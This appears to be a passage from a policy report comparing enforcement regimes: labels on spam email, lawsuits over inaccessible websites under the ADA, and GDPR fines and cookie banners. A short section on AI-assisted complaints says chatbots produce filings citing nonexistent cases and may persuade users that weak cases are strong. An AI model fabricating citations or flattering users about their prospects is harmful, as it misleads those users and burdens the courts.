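| November 2003 | 29.1 | "@" added, from June |
| February 2004 | 27.9 | Unchanged |

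Spam rose more than tenfold under the first two versions and fell by over 40% after the third. The timing makes the "@" look effective, but the legislature had also doubled the maximum fine in December 2002, and Park and colleagues credit better blocking technology along with the legal measures as a whole. The FTC knew of no study that had isolated the symbol's effect.

In *Policy-Mandated Labels Such as "Adv:" in Email Subject Headers* (2005), Carl Malamud, an internet engineer, argued that the subject line was a poor place for required labels. He imagined a lawyer who obeys a label law by putting the label at the end of a subject line hundreds of characters long, where no reader will see it. When the regulator requires the label to come first, the lawyer writes it in Hebrew characters, which some recipients' software cannot display. Malamud also noted that a Florida lawyer advertising to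 people in Colorado and Korea would have needed three differently worded labels before any description of the message. He preferred to put labels in a separate field in the message's technical header, where software could read them and they would not clutter the subject line, but he reported that engineers widely doubted that labels of any kind would work.

### The FTC's argument

The FTC reasoned that legitimate marketers would probably obey a national labeling law, but that one more requirement would not change the behavior of fraudulent spammers, who were already breaking CAN-SPAM and often other laws.

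A filter that deletes labeled mail would therefore remove the wrong messages. Suppose, for illustration, that an inbox receives ten labeled advertisements from honest companies and ninety unlabeled ones from fraudsters each week, and that the provider's existing filter catches eighty of the ninety. Deleting labeled mail as well would remove the ten honest advertisements and leave the ten fraudulent ones that the filter missed. Recipients who never saw a label might also wonder whether an unlabeled message was trustworthy.

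A label also would not help catch the fraudsters. CAN-SPAM already banned their favorite techniques, so proving a violation was easier than finding the sender, and a missing label does not help identify who sent a message. It would only let prosecutors add another charge once they had found the spammer. The agency noted that the people most exposed to a new charge would be marketers who generally obeyed the law, were easy to find and had forgotten a label.

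The FTC thought that consumers who disliked advertising already had better tools, such as filters that learned from complaints and settings that accepted mail only from people in the user's address book. To find spammers, it favored authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it claims.

The evidence is weak for the prediction that honest marketers would comply, and a British finding that the FTC itself cited casts doubt on it. A parliamentary group reported in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the UK, even by organizations that otherwise considered themselves law-abiding, did not meet a requirement to be clearly identifiable as advertising. Companies may ignore a label that loses them readers if nobody enforces it. The argument about catching spammers is stronger, because Missouri's failed suits and California's default judgment both support it.

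### The case for a label anyway

Consumer groups accepted much of this and still wanted the label. Consumer Action told the FTC that a label would help people identify many unwanted messages, even if it did not stop the worst senders. It said the label would also show which companies followed the rules, so people might feel safer opening those companies' messages or opting out of them. The Consumer Federation of America supported the label as a fallback, because it had wanted Congress to require consent before companies sent any advertising. Most individuals who wrote to the FTC about labels supported them, while 40 of the 47 industry groups that did so opposed them.

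The FTC voted 4–1 to send its report to Congress. Commissioner Jon Leibowitz dissented. He agreed that a label would do little against fraud but argued that his colleagues had answered the wrong question, because Congress had asked about helping people sort or delete ordinary advertising. He pointed out that the opposition in Congress had come from legitimate marketers, who feared that people would not read labeled mail. He also cited a survey in which 82% of respondents considered unsolicited bulk email unwelcome spam even when it came from a legitimate business.

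Leibowitz also cited the FTC's own findings to argue against its position. Few providers had filtered on the state labels, so he saw no reason to expect them to start deleting honest advertisements under a national one. And because filters were catching more fraud, a growing share of the mail that reached people came from companies that would comply. In the invented example, if a filter caught 88 of the 90 fraudulent messages, twelve advertisements would reach the inbox, and a label would identify ten of them.

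Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour agreed with Leibowitz about the purpose of a label and thought the report should have said more about helping people avoid mail from legitimate marketers. But she voted with the majority because existing filters seemed to give consumers acceptable tools. She and Leibowitz therefore disagreed only about whether a modest convenience was worth adding to the ones people already had. For a label meant to inform people, Leibowitz had the stronger argument, because voluntary filters cannot reveal anything the sender has chosen not to disclose.

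### The label for sexually explicit email

Congress did impose one national label, for commercial email containing sexually explicit material. Since May 19, 2004, an FTC rule under CAN-SPAM has required "SEXUALLY-EXPLICIT:" in the subject line of these emails unless the recipient has agreed to receive them. When opened, the message may initially show only the label, the sender's postal address, a way to opt out and instructions for reaching the rest. The FTC compared this opening view to a brown paper wrapper.

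The agency enforced this label far more actively than the states had enforced theirs. It filed its first case in January 2005 and a second in May, and courts froze the defendants' assets in both. In July it announced seven more, which the Justice Department brought on its behalf. Four of those cases settled, and the defendants, who had used affiliates to send the email, had to pay civil penalties and monitor their affiliates from then on.

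Pornographic spam declined over the same period. At one large internet provider, sexually oriented messages fell from 23% of incoming email in January and February 2004 to 6% in the same months of 2005. The security company Clearswift found that such messages made up 5% of the spam it analyzed in July 2005, about a quarter of the 2003 level. Users reported a smaller change in a Pew survey, where the share who said they had ever received pornographic spam fell from 71% to 63% in a year.

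This evidence suggests that the label explains little of the drop. In early 2005, only 25% of the sexually oriented email reaching one provider carried the label, so three-quarters of those messages seem to have broken the rule almost a year after it took effect. That rate was still much higher than the 2% for "ADV", though the samples differ and one national rule is easier to follow than differing state rules. The FTC's lawsuits also came too late to explain most of the drop. It filed the first one on January 3, 2005, just as the provider began its second measurement. Senders may have stopped because they feared prosecution, and better filters may have made the business less profitable. The FTC thought that law enforcement and filtering had both probably contributed, but would not attribute the decline to any single development.

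### Where AI differs from email

The FTC's reasoning applies to AI content when the person publishing it decides whether to add the label. A magazine will probably disclose an AI-generated illustration, but someone who fakes a politician's voice to deceive voters will not, and investigators can't charge anyone for the missing label until they know who made the recording. People may also mistake unlabeled fakes for genuine recordings. Leibowitz's reply applies too, because a magazine's labels help readers who want to know which of its pictures are AI-generated, even if the faker doesn't label the recording.

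AI labels differ from spam labels in who can apply them. Spammers could hide behind forged addresses and hijacked computers, so no company could add "ADV:" to their messages. But a few companies run the most widely used AI image, video and voice generators, and each can mark everything its system produces. This is why Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format.

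Marking at the source also makes enforcement easier. A regulator can check whether a known company marks its output by generating an image with the company's tool and testing for the mark, without tracing an anonymous image. Requiring a separate signal for software also follows Malamud's advice, since the visible label can then use whatever words suit human readers.

South Korean regulators have also recently focused on companies that send bulk messages on behalf of others. To keep their certification, these companies must meet 16 criteria, including filters for banned words, and they face annual reviews, according to *South Korea Mandates Anti-Spam Measures for Bulk Messaging Providers* (2026). The government also raised the maximum fine for illegal spam to 6% of relevant revenue, according to MLex's *South Korea raises fines for illegal spam senders* (2026).

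Control at the source also has gaps. People can download free AI models, run them on their own computers and turn off the marking, and no company sees what they make. Others will alter marked files until detectors no longer recognize them, much as Korean advertisers put a dot in the middle of a word. With these users, a regulator is in the same position as Missouri was: it has found a violation but has nobody to serve with a lawsuit.

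## Why do inaccessible websites draw thousands of lawsuits a year?

An online shop that leaves its product photos without text descriptions is easier to track down than a spammer. It has a name, an address and usually some money, and anyone can find the fault with a free scanning tool. American law lets blind customers sue over it and makes the shop pay their lawyers if they win. Plaintiffs filed 3,117 federal lawsuits over inaccessible websites in 2025, about sixty times the number of cases that all enforcers together brought in CAN-SPAM's first two years. An annual audit still finds accessibility faults on about 96% of the web's leading home pages.

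### A 1990 law meets the web

Title III of the ADA forbids disability discrimination in any "place of public accommodation". Congress defined the term in 1990 with a list of businesses such as hotels, restaurants and shops. As *Which Court's Opinion is Best* points out, the list does not mention websites. Congress has never added them, so judges have had to decide whether a website counts.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about which websites the law covers, and each court's rulings bind the trial courts in its own group of states, or circuit. According to *Websites Apps Accessibility and Extraterritoriality Under Title III* (Ruddy, 2019), the Third, Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits apply the law to a website or app only if it has some connection to a physical place. The First and Seventh Circuits have read the law more broadly, in cases about insurance.

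Domino's, the pizza chain, has the best-known website with such a connection. Guillermo Robles, a blind customer, sued the company in 2016 because its website and app did not work with a screen reader. The Ninth Circuit held that Title III covered both, and in October 2019 the Supreme Court declined to hear Domino's appeal. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Passes On Domino’s ADA Website Case* (2019) explains that this left the wider disagreement unresolved, because only a case against a business without premises would force the Court to settle it.

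Courts disagree about whether the law covers businesses that exist only online. A California appeals court decided in 2022 that it does not, according to Troutman (2022). Mondaq's *Minnesota District Court Says Web-Only Businesses Are Subject to Title III* reports that a federal trial court ruled the opposite way. Most federal trial judges in New York also think the law covers online-only businesses, but Crowell's *What Is a “Place”?* (2024) describes a contrary ruling by the chief judge of the federal court in Manhattan. In Florida, the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a blind customer of the grocery chain Winn-Dixie in 2021 but later withdrew its opinion, as The Regulatory Review's *Federal Courts Disagree Over Accessibility Online* recounts. Nakata (2026), in *Accessibility Legal Update August 2026*, finds that the court has not clearly said since then how closely a website must be connected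 to a physical place for the law to apply.

An online shop has customers in every state, so people suing it can often choose a favorable court. New York's federal courts received 1,021 website suits in 2025, while California's received four. Launey and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, a firm that defends businesses in these cases, think the difference is likely due to how the courts treat online-only businesses.

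### A duty without a technical standard

Title III requires equal access but does not define an accessible website. Courts usually turn to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international set of testable rules, such as one requiring that every meaningful image have a text alternative. Level Access, a company that sells accessibility services, calls WCAG 2.1 at the middle level, AA, the de facto standard in private suits. But no federal rule makes that standard binding on private websites, so a business that meets it can't be sure a judge will find that it complied with Title III. The Justice Department proposed website regulations in 2010 but never adopted any for private businesses, and its later guidance is not binding.

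The department did adopt WCAG 2.1 AA for state and local governments in 2024. In April 2026, four days before the first deadline, it extended the deadlines to April 2027 for larger governments and April 2028 for smaller ones (LoPresti 2026, *Who gets sued*). The National Federation of the Blind sued the next month to restore the original dates. In August, the department was still considering making the rule less burdensome, Nakata reports. Vu (2026), in *2026 Crystal Ball*, expected no new regulations for private businesses this year.

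Without a standard, a company cannot end a case early by proving that it complied, and a plaintiff can nearly always find some fault. John Magliery, a defense lawyer interviewed in *The Economics of ADA Website Claims* (Rosenthal, 2026), says most of his clients have already taken some steps and that the usual dispute is whether they did enough. Arguing that point requires lawyers and experts, so defendants will pay more to settle.

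In a 2019 article on LFLegal, the disability rights lawyer Lainey Feingold doubted that a lack of regulations had caused the surge in lawsuits. Advocates had sued the retailer Target over its website more than ten years earlier, when there were no regulations either, and the guidelines have been available since 1999. Her argument is a fair response to companies that plead ignorance, but it doesn't help those that have followed the guidelines and still have to pay lawyers to prove it.

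### From a scan to a settlement

Suppose a small company sells handbags online. A law firm that specializes in accessibility lawsuits runs the site through a free tool such as WAVE or Google Lighthouse, which in about thirty seconds lists images without descriptions and buttons without labels. A blind client then visits the site with a screen reader and notes which of these faults got in the way. People who visit businesses to check whether they comply with the law are called "testers".

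The firm copies an earlier complaint and changes the details, though some firms change too little. In *Mendez v. Apple*, a federal judge in New York ruled against a plaintiff who had identified no specific barrier on Apple's site, remarking that "those who live by the photocopier shall die by the photocopier". The complaint will probably ask for money and a court order to fix the site. Accessibility.com's *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026) reviewed 92 complaints from that month and found that 90% requested such an order, 66% requested compensatory damages and 59% were filed on behalf of a proposed nationwide class.

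In Rosenthal's example, the shop's owner can settle for $5,000 or defend the case for $25,000. An owner who fights and wins is still $20,000 worse off than one who settles, because American courts seldom make a losing plaintiff cover the defendant's legal costs. Reliable figures for actual settlements are scarce because the parties usually keep them private. Koya (2026), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, gives an average of $10,000 to $25,000 for serial ADA suits, but the figure comes from an accessibility consultancy's blog and includes suits over physical barriers. A range of $5,000 to $25,000 for settlements is therefore only a rough guide.

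Each new case costs the plaintiff's lawyer so little that suing is financially worthwhile even at the bottom of that range. A hundred copied complaints that each settled for $5,000 would bring in $500,000.

The ADA lets private plaintiffs recover legal fees but not damages, so they must seek damages under state or local law. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act provides at least $4,000 for each violation, and New York's state and city human rights laws allow damages for the harm suffered. Lawyers often combine these claims with an ADA claim. Level Access describes a 2023 complaint against the toy maker Hasbro that relied on the ADA and three New York laws.

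A defendant can also fix the website and ask the judge to dismiss the case because there is nothing left to order. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs have not won, and cannot collect legal fees under the ADA, if the defendant changes course voluntarily. The plaintiff's lawyer therefore does better by settling before the repair is complete, and the shop may find it cheaper to settle quickly than to repair the site properly. After settling, neither has much reason to check whether blind customers can use the site.

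This may help explain why so many defendants are sued again. UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counted 1,427 suits that year against companies that had been sued before, or 45% of federal filings by its count. The salad chain Sweetgreen settled an accessibility suit in 2016 and faced a nearly identical one in 2024.

### How many suits, and who files them

Launey and Vu counted 3,117 federal suits over website accessibility in 2025, 27% more than the 2,452 they counted in 2024. These suits made up 36% of the 8,667 federal suits under Title III, most of which concern physical barriers such as missing ramps. Launey and Vu search a court news service's case descriptions for keywords, then remove by hand the suits that mention a website but are not about access to it. Their count misses cases whose descriptions lack the keywords, and it excludes state court suits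 and demand letters that businesses settle before anyone sues.

Companies that sell accessibility services publish higher totals that include state courts. UsableNet, which includes suits over mobile apps and video, counted 5,114 in 2025: 3,195 in federal court and 1,919 in the state courts of New York and California. EcomBack counted 3,948 in all courts. LoPresti, a consultant who compared the methods, warns against adding one publisher's state figures to another's federal figures, because none of them explains how it counts a case that appears in both state and federal court.

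The vendors' counts also conflict. EcomBack found 787 suits in California, while UsableNet's monthly figures for the state add up to only 226. UsableNet reports that federal filings fell slightly in 2025, while Launey and Vu found a 27% rise. Their federal totals for 2025 are close, so they must disagree mainly about 2024. Plaintiffs file several thousand suits a year, but the reported yearly changes are less reliable.

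A small number of plaintiffs and law firms file most of the suits. Accessibility.com found that repeat plaintiffs brought 97% of the October 2026 complaints it reviewed, and one of those plaintiffs had 117 earlier cases in the site's archive. Barclay Damon's *Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026) traced more than 145 suits to four testers, whose shared law firm had filed about 600 suits in New York's federal courts. According to UsableNet's *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024*, ten law firms and about 25 repeat plaintiffs accounted for 84% of all cases in 2023.

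The pattern extends to ADA suits in general. Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 505 Title III suits of all kinds in Illinois in the first half of 2026, 336 of them filed by one firm. In Minnesota, one firm filed 121 of 124. Website suits are also concentrated in a few states, with New York, Florida and Illinois receiving 82% of the federal ones in 2025.

The totals therefore depend heavily on the business decisions of a few law firms. One firm's share of federal website filings fell from 55% in September 2026 to 34% in October, by Accessibility.com's count. Launey and Vu attribute much of the 2025 increase to lawyers who were new to the field. A rise in lawsuits does not necessarily mean that websites have become less accessible or that more disabled people have had trouble using them.

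### Complaints written with AI

Chatbots have made it practical to sue without a lawyer. People representing themselves filed 1,867 federal Title III suits in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 1,774 in all of 2024, a 40% increase in the monthly rate (Vu, 2025). Vu believes most of the self-represented plaintiffs her firm encounters use AI, because they cite nonexistent cases and file long briefs faster than anyone could type them.

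These plaintiffs have no lawyer, so they can't make the defendant pay legal fees, and federal law gives them no damages. They can make money only through state law or a settlement. But suing takes little more than their time, and they can use a chatbot to answer every motion. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Vu describes opponents who responded to her filings within an hour. The longer such a fight lasts, the more a defendant will pay to avoid it. A lawyer working for a share of the proceeds would usually drop a weak case, but a chatbot may persuade its user that the case is strong.

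How much this has affected website suits is unclear. Vu's 40% covers every kind of Title III suit. Her team of five partners handled at least four cases against AI-assisted opponents between mid-2025 and March 2026, but that count does not separate website cases from other ADA claims. The firms that copied complaints by the hundred did so before chatbots were good enough to help. Koya worries that many careless filings will make judges more suspicious of disabled plaintiffs, including those with real grievances. Chatbots could also help a blind customer whose claim is too small to interest a lawyer.

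### Do the suits make websites more accessible?

WebAIM, an accessibility organization, scans the home pages of a million leading websites each year for accessibility faults that software can detect. The table shows the failure rates from these scans, as compiled in *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026), alongside Launey and Vu's counts of federal lawsuits.

| Year | Federal website suits | Home pages with detectable faults |
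|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,256 | 97.8% |
| 2020 | 2,523 | 98.1% |
| 2021 | 2,895 | 97.4% |
| 2022 | 3,255 | 96.8% |
| 2023 | 2,794 | 96.3% |
| 2024 | 2,452 | 95.9% |
| 2025 | 3,117 | 94.8% |
| 2026 | Full year not yet available | 95.9% |

Plaintiffs filed more than 19,000 federal suits between 2019 and 2025, and the failure rate fell by three percentage points before rising again in 2026. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that average errors per page also rose over the last year, from 51 to 56.1. Six faults, including faint text and missing image descriptions, make up 96% of the errors and have topped the list in every edition.

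The audit is a crude measure of the lawsuits' effect. It includes foreign sites that American courts will never reach. It also checks only home pages, where a single faint line of text counts as a failure, so it cannot detect a checkout page that a blind customer can now use. Pages have also become more complicated, so errors might have risen faster without the threat of a suit.

A simpler explanation may be that the owner of an inaccessible site is unlikely to be sued. About 959,000 of the million home pages failed in 2026. Even if each of the 3,117 federal suits in 2025 had been against a different one of them, only about 0.3% would have been sued. At that rate, owners who think only about penalties have little to fear.

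Plaintiffs sue well-known shops much more often. UsableNet found that 36% of the top 500 online retailers received at least one suit in 2025. That is above the one-in-three chance at which repairs became worthwhile in the earlier invented example, where a suit cost $15,000 and repairs cost $5,000 a year. However, keeping a large shop's website accessible probably costs much more than $5,000 a year. Shopping sites do not show much improvement. WebAIM (2025) found more errors on them than on any other category of site, and the fewest on government sites. That does not prove the suits are useless, since shop pages have many images and buttons where errors can occur, and plaintiffs may choose the worst sites to sue.

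Researchers came closer to a direct test by examining archived copies of five organizations' websites from the years around their lawsuits. They compared each site with a random group of sites and with the site of a similar company that had not been sued. The evidence suggested that the suits had improved the sites of Atlanta's transit authority, Southwest Airlines and Priceline, but it was weaker for AOL and the jewelry chain Claire's. The five cases were hand-picked and came before the present wave of copied complaints, so they cannot settle the question. They make it plausible that a lawsuit can improve the defendant's own site, which is a much smaller effect than persuading other companies to fix theirs in advance.

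### Advocates and businesses

Businesses complain that the law rewards people for finding faults they never needed fixed. Koya cites research by the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform institute that attributes more than 80% of ADA cases to plaintiffs who file at least eight suits a year. Defendants are often small. UsableNet found that 64% of the companies sued in 2025 had less than $25 million in annual revenue, and Magliery says that law firms look for defendants for whom fighting a suit costs more than paying to settle it.

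Supporters of private suits reply that nobody else enforces the law on this scale. The Justice Department steps in only for egregious cases, according to Level Access. Feingold argues that people who need civil rights protection typically cannot afford a lawyer, and that this is why Congress made violators pay the legal fees. A ban on repeat plaintiffs would also remove most of the people who sue. Blind people who use the web every day find the same missing labels on many sites, so someone who sues each time will soon look like a serial plaintiff.

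But Feingold calls the copied complaints unethical, because lawyers collect their fees and move on without checking whether anyone can use the site, and because the publicity makes disabled people in general look greedy. In 2019 the National Federation of the Blind urged lawyers to contact a business before suing, where possible, and to publish settlements that set out the repairs and a timetable. Unlike the copied complaints, an older style of lawsuit led to specific repairs. The National Association of the Deaf sued Harvard and another university in 2015 over online videos without accurate captions. The settlements took until 2020 and cost the universities more than $1.5 million in legal fees, but they required captions across the universities' platforms.

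Advocates and businesses therefore agree about much of what is wrong with the cheapest lawsuits, but they want different remedies. Businesses want fewer people to be able to sue, while advocates want settlements that require defendants to fix their websites.

### Attempts to curb the lawsuits

Judges have mainly used standing to limit these lawsuits. The plaintiff in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* had sued hundreds of hotels because their websites did not say whether they had accessible rooms, regardless of whether she meant to stay there. She dropped her claims, and in 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether testers like her may sue. Justice Clarence Thomas would have held that she lacked standing, because the ADA bans discrimination but "does not create a right to information". He contrasted it with the federal housing law, which entitles people to truthful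 answers about available homes. The Court has let testers sue under that law. On his reasoning, a tester might have a better claim under a law that expressly requires disclosure.

The outcome for a tester now varies by court, as two rulings from August 2026 described by Nakata show. In New York, a blind man who sued a seller of leather goods lost after testifying. The judge concluded that he was only a tester and did not intend to return to the shop, which had never sold the Brazilian leather he said he wanted. In Florida, another blind tester won a default judgment against a clothing store, and the court accepted his statement that he planned to visit soon. Nakata objects to the New York approach because people cannot know what a shop sells until they have searched its website, which an inaccessible site prevents them from doing.

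Stricter federal judges have pushed many of the suits into state courts. Website suits in New York's federal courts fell 60%, from 2,560 in 2022 to 1,021 in 2025. But UsableNet's monthly figures for New York's state and federal courts together total more than 2,700 for 2025, so most suits there now seem to go to state judges. In California, federal judges often refuse to hear the state claims that carry damages, so many plaintiffs now file in state court, according to JD Supra's *ADA Title III Federal Lawsuit Filings Fall Slightly to 8,667 in 2025*.

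Legislators have tried to give businesses time to make repairs. In February 2018 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required people to give notice of a physical barrier and wait before suing. Disability groups campaigned against it, and the Senate did not pass it. Missouri, Utah and Georgia have since passed laws against abusive filings, according to Level Access' *2024 U.S. Web Accessibility Litigation*. Barclay Damon knew of no such law in February 2026, so these laws are probably too new to have shown results.

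Many businesses have tried to protect themselves from lawsuits with an overlay, or widget, which is software added to a website that vendors say will make it accessible automatically, without changes to the underlying pages. The FTC ordered accessiBe, a leading vendor, to pay $1 million over misleading claims about its tool, according to reports collected in UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2025). The National Federation of the Blind had earlier banned the company from its national convention.

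Overlays do not stop plaintiffs from suing. By EcomBack's count, 983 of the 3,948 suits in 2025, or 25%, were against websites that had one. This does not show whether overlays reduce the risk of a suit, because nobody has reported what share of comparable shops use them. If the share is 25%, overlays make no difference to the odds of being sued, and if it is 40%, they halve them. UsableNet, which sells repairs, nevertheless cites similar figures of its own as proof that overlays offer little protection. A better reason to doubt overlays is that they usually leave the faults in the page's code and can interfere with the screen readers they are meant to help. Repairs can help defeat a suit. Level Access reports that one retailer obtained a dismissal in 2026 with the help of records showing continuing work on its site.

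## Why does the GDPR produce a few very large fines and many slow cases?

Anyone in the EU who thinks a company has mishandled their personal data can complain to a regulator without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The regulator investigates and can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Complaints are therefore plentiful and some fines are very large, but public officials have to do all the work of investigating and deciding cases. Many of the largest technology companies run their European business from Ireland, so the hardest cases go to one office in Dublin. By January 2026, Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion of Europe's €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland has collected about €20 million, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Decisions* page.

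### Two routes for the same complaint

In May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, noyb, a campaign group in Vienna, filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing them of forcing users to accept new privacy policies. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, handled the Google complaint because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet have the power to decide how the company used the data. The CNIL fined Google €50 million in 2019. France's highest administrative court rejected the company's appeal in June 2020, about two years after the complaint.

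The other three services had their European headquarters in Dublin, so their cases went through the one-stop shop, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority. People complain to the authority in their own country, which passes cross-border complaints to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates, hears the company and circulates a draft decision. The other authorities concerned have four weeks to object. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft. If it rejects one, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit. The Board's ruling binds the lead authority, which then issues a final decision that the company can challenge in court.

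Ireland circulated its draft decisions on Facebook and Instagram in October 2021, 41 months after the complaints. Other authorities objected to its view that a contract with users could justify personalized advertising, and the Board overturned the drafts in December 2022. The next month Ireland announced fines totaling €390 million against Meta, which owns both services. The GDPR sets deadlines for the objections and for the Board's ruling, but none for the investigation, which took most of the time.

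Meta did not have to pay immediately, because in Ireland a fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect while an appeal is pending. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) lists the sums by year.

| Year | Fines imposed by Ireland | Paid by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
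| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |

Meta can have paid hardly any of the €390 million, whether it belongs to 2022 or 2023. The regulator told the newspaper that most of the unpaid fines were under appeal. An appeal can make sense even for a company that expects to lose. If a company earns 5% a year on its money and owes no interest on a €530 million fine, each year of delay is worth €26.5 million, which would cover large legal fees.

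### Who counts what

DLA Piper's €7.1 billion total counts fines that authorities in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the UK have made public. Three fines make up more than a third of it: €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, €746 million against Amazon in Luxembourg in 2021, and €530 million against TikTok in Ireland in 2025 for sending data to China. The total is imprecise because some authorities keep their fines confidential, companies have had others overturned on appeal, and France's €1.1 billion includes fines under other privacy laws.

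The *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) from CMS, another law firm, gives a lower total of €6.11 billion and an average fine of €2.28 million, which implies about 2,700 fines in almost eight years. CMS believes the true number of cases is significantly higher, because its tracker misses many of them. A few giant fines also pull up the average, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary company might pay.

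Data protection authorities reported €1.15 billion in fines for 2025 to the EDPB. They opened 414 cross-border cases that year and reached 572 final decisions through the one-stop shop. Ireland's fines totaled €530,773,000, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and all but €773,000 of that came from one case against TikTok.

Complaints are growing faster than regulators' resources for handling them. The Irish regulator received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, while its budget rose by less than 4% to €29 million. The regulator says many people now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the files longer and more complicated. Spain's authority received over 30,000 complaints in 2025, the most in its history, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

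### Why so few cases end in a fine

On average, only 1.3% of cases before the EU's data protection authorities end in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day*, which used the Board's statistics. PPC Land's *GDPR enforcement data shows low fine rates across European authorities* reports that this average covers 2018 to 2023 and that the highest rates were in Slovakia (6.84%), Bulgaria (4.19%) and Cyprus (3.12%).

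noyb treats the 1.3% as evidence of inactivity, but the figure depends on what authorities call a case. Ireland's 16,160 included requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to complaint handling. About 42% of the complaints it received concerned people's right to see the data an organization holds about them. The regulator found that most of these grew out of some other quarrel, such as a souring relationship between an employee and an employer. Few people would expect a fine for that if the employer hands over the file. In such cases the regulator usually reminds the organization of its duties and closes the complaint once the person is satisfied.

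The delays are harder to excuse. Two-thirds of the complaints Ireland concluded in 2025 had arrived in earlier years. Other countries are slow too. In August 2020 noyb filed 101 complaints across Europe about websites that sent visitors' data to Google and Meta in the United States. noyb's *101 complaints overview* (2023) shows that 73 were still pending three years later. Sweden had closed all six of its cases and Poland none of its five.

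Critics still single out Ireland. According to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech says Irish association*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties calculated in 2023 that the Board had overruled Ireland in 75% of its decisions in European cases, and that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended in an "amicable resolution" between the company and the complainant. An amicable resolution can give one person what they asked for while the company goes on treating everyone else as before. Ireland still relies heavily on these resolutions. In 2025 it concluded 208 cross-border complaints and notified other authorities of 163 amicable resolutions.

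Open disputes between the authorities have become less common, however. The Board had issued 11 binding decisions by December 2023 (EDPB, 2023), but it issued none in 2024 or 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The Board takes this as a sign of growing consensus. That may be true of the drafts Ireland has circulated, but a lack of disputes is not evidence about complaints that never reach a draft.

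The Council for Civil Liberties also argued that money was not the problem, because the authorities' combined budget had doubled between 2016 and 2022, to more than €320 million. That budget has to cover supervision of every school, hospital and shop in the EU as well as the technology companies. Ireland's regulator has 295 staff and concluded four large-scale inquiries in 2025. The fines it imposes go to the state, so they do not fund its later cases.

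### Deadlines from 2027

Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which the EU published on December 12, 2025, will limit how long an investigation can take (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules*). *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2025) contains the text. The authority that receives a cross-border complaint will have six weeks to pass it on, and the presumed lead authority will have another six weeks to accept the case or ask the Board to decide who should lead. The lead authority must then circulate a draft decision within 15 months, which it can extend once by up to 12 months in complex cases. A simpler procedure for routine cases has a 12-month limit.

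The regulation is also meant to bring out disagreements earlier. The lead authority must send its peers a summary of the main issues within three months of accepting a case, and they can comment on it. If the authorities still cannot agree on what a complaint-based investigation should cover, the Board will decide before the lead authority continues. In complaints about individual rights, such as access to one's own data, an authority can close the case once the company has fixed the problem, unless the complainant objects within four weeks.

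Missing a deadline has mild consequences. A late decision is still valid, though the complainant can cite the delay when suing the authority for failing to handle the complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that had warned of a need to act can impose temporary measures in its own country.

The new limits will apply only to complaints filed and investigations opened after April 2, 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* explains. A complaint filed that month could therefore wait until September 2029 for a draft decision, even if regulators met every deadline. Civil rights advocates consider the limits insufficient, according to heise online's *GDPR*, a news report on the final vote. The regulation would have helped in the Facebook and Instagram cases, where the draft took 41 months, but it does not shorten the court appeals that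 delay most of Ireland's fines.

### Cookie banners as a test

Most of these cases concern things that happen on a company's own servers, but any visitor can see a cookie banner. Cookies are small files that a website stores in visitors' browsers, often to track them for advertising. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get consent before storing cookies it does not strictly need, and the GDPR defines consent as a free choice. Most regulators take this to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting, so a banner with an "accept" button and no way to refuse is a violation that outsiders can see.

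Researchers can check thousands of cookie banners automatically. The software opens a page, finds the banner and searches its buttons for words such as "reject" or "decline". If the crawler in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cannot refuse cookies directly, it looks for a way to do so in the settings panel. If that also fails, it flags the notice for a person to examine.

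*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record, based on archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the six years from September 2018 to September 2024, the share offering a reject button rose from 2.94% to 30.66%. The study credits some of the improvement to fines from the CNIL, where one of the researchers works. The software found only about half of the banners that people found by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

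France acted outside the GDPR's one-stop shop by enforcing the ePrivacy Directive. The directive has no lead authority, so each country enforces it against any company that reaches its residents. On December 31, 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users needed several clicks to refuse cookies but only one to accept them. The CNIL did not have to send Ireland a complaint or wait for a draft decision. Google announced a new cookie banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU.

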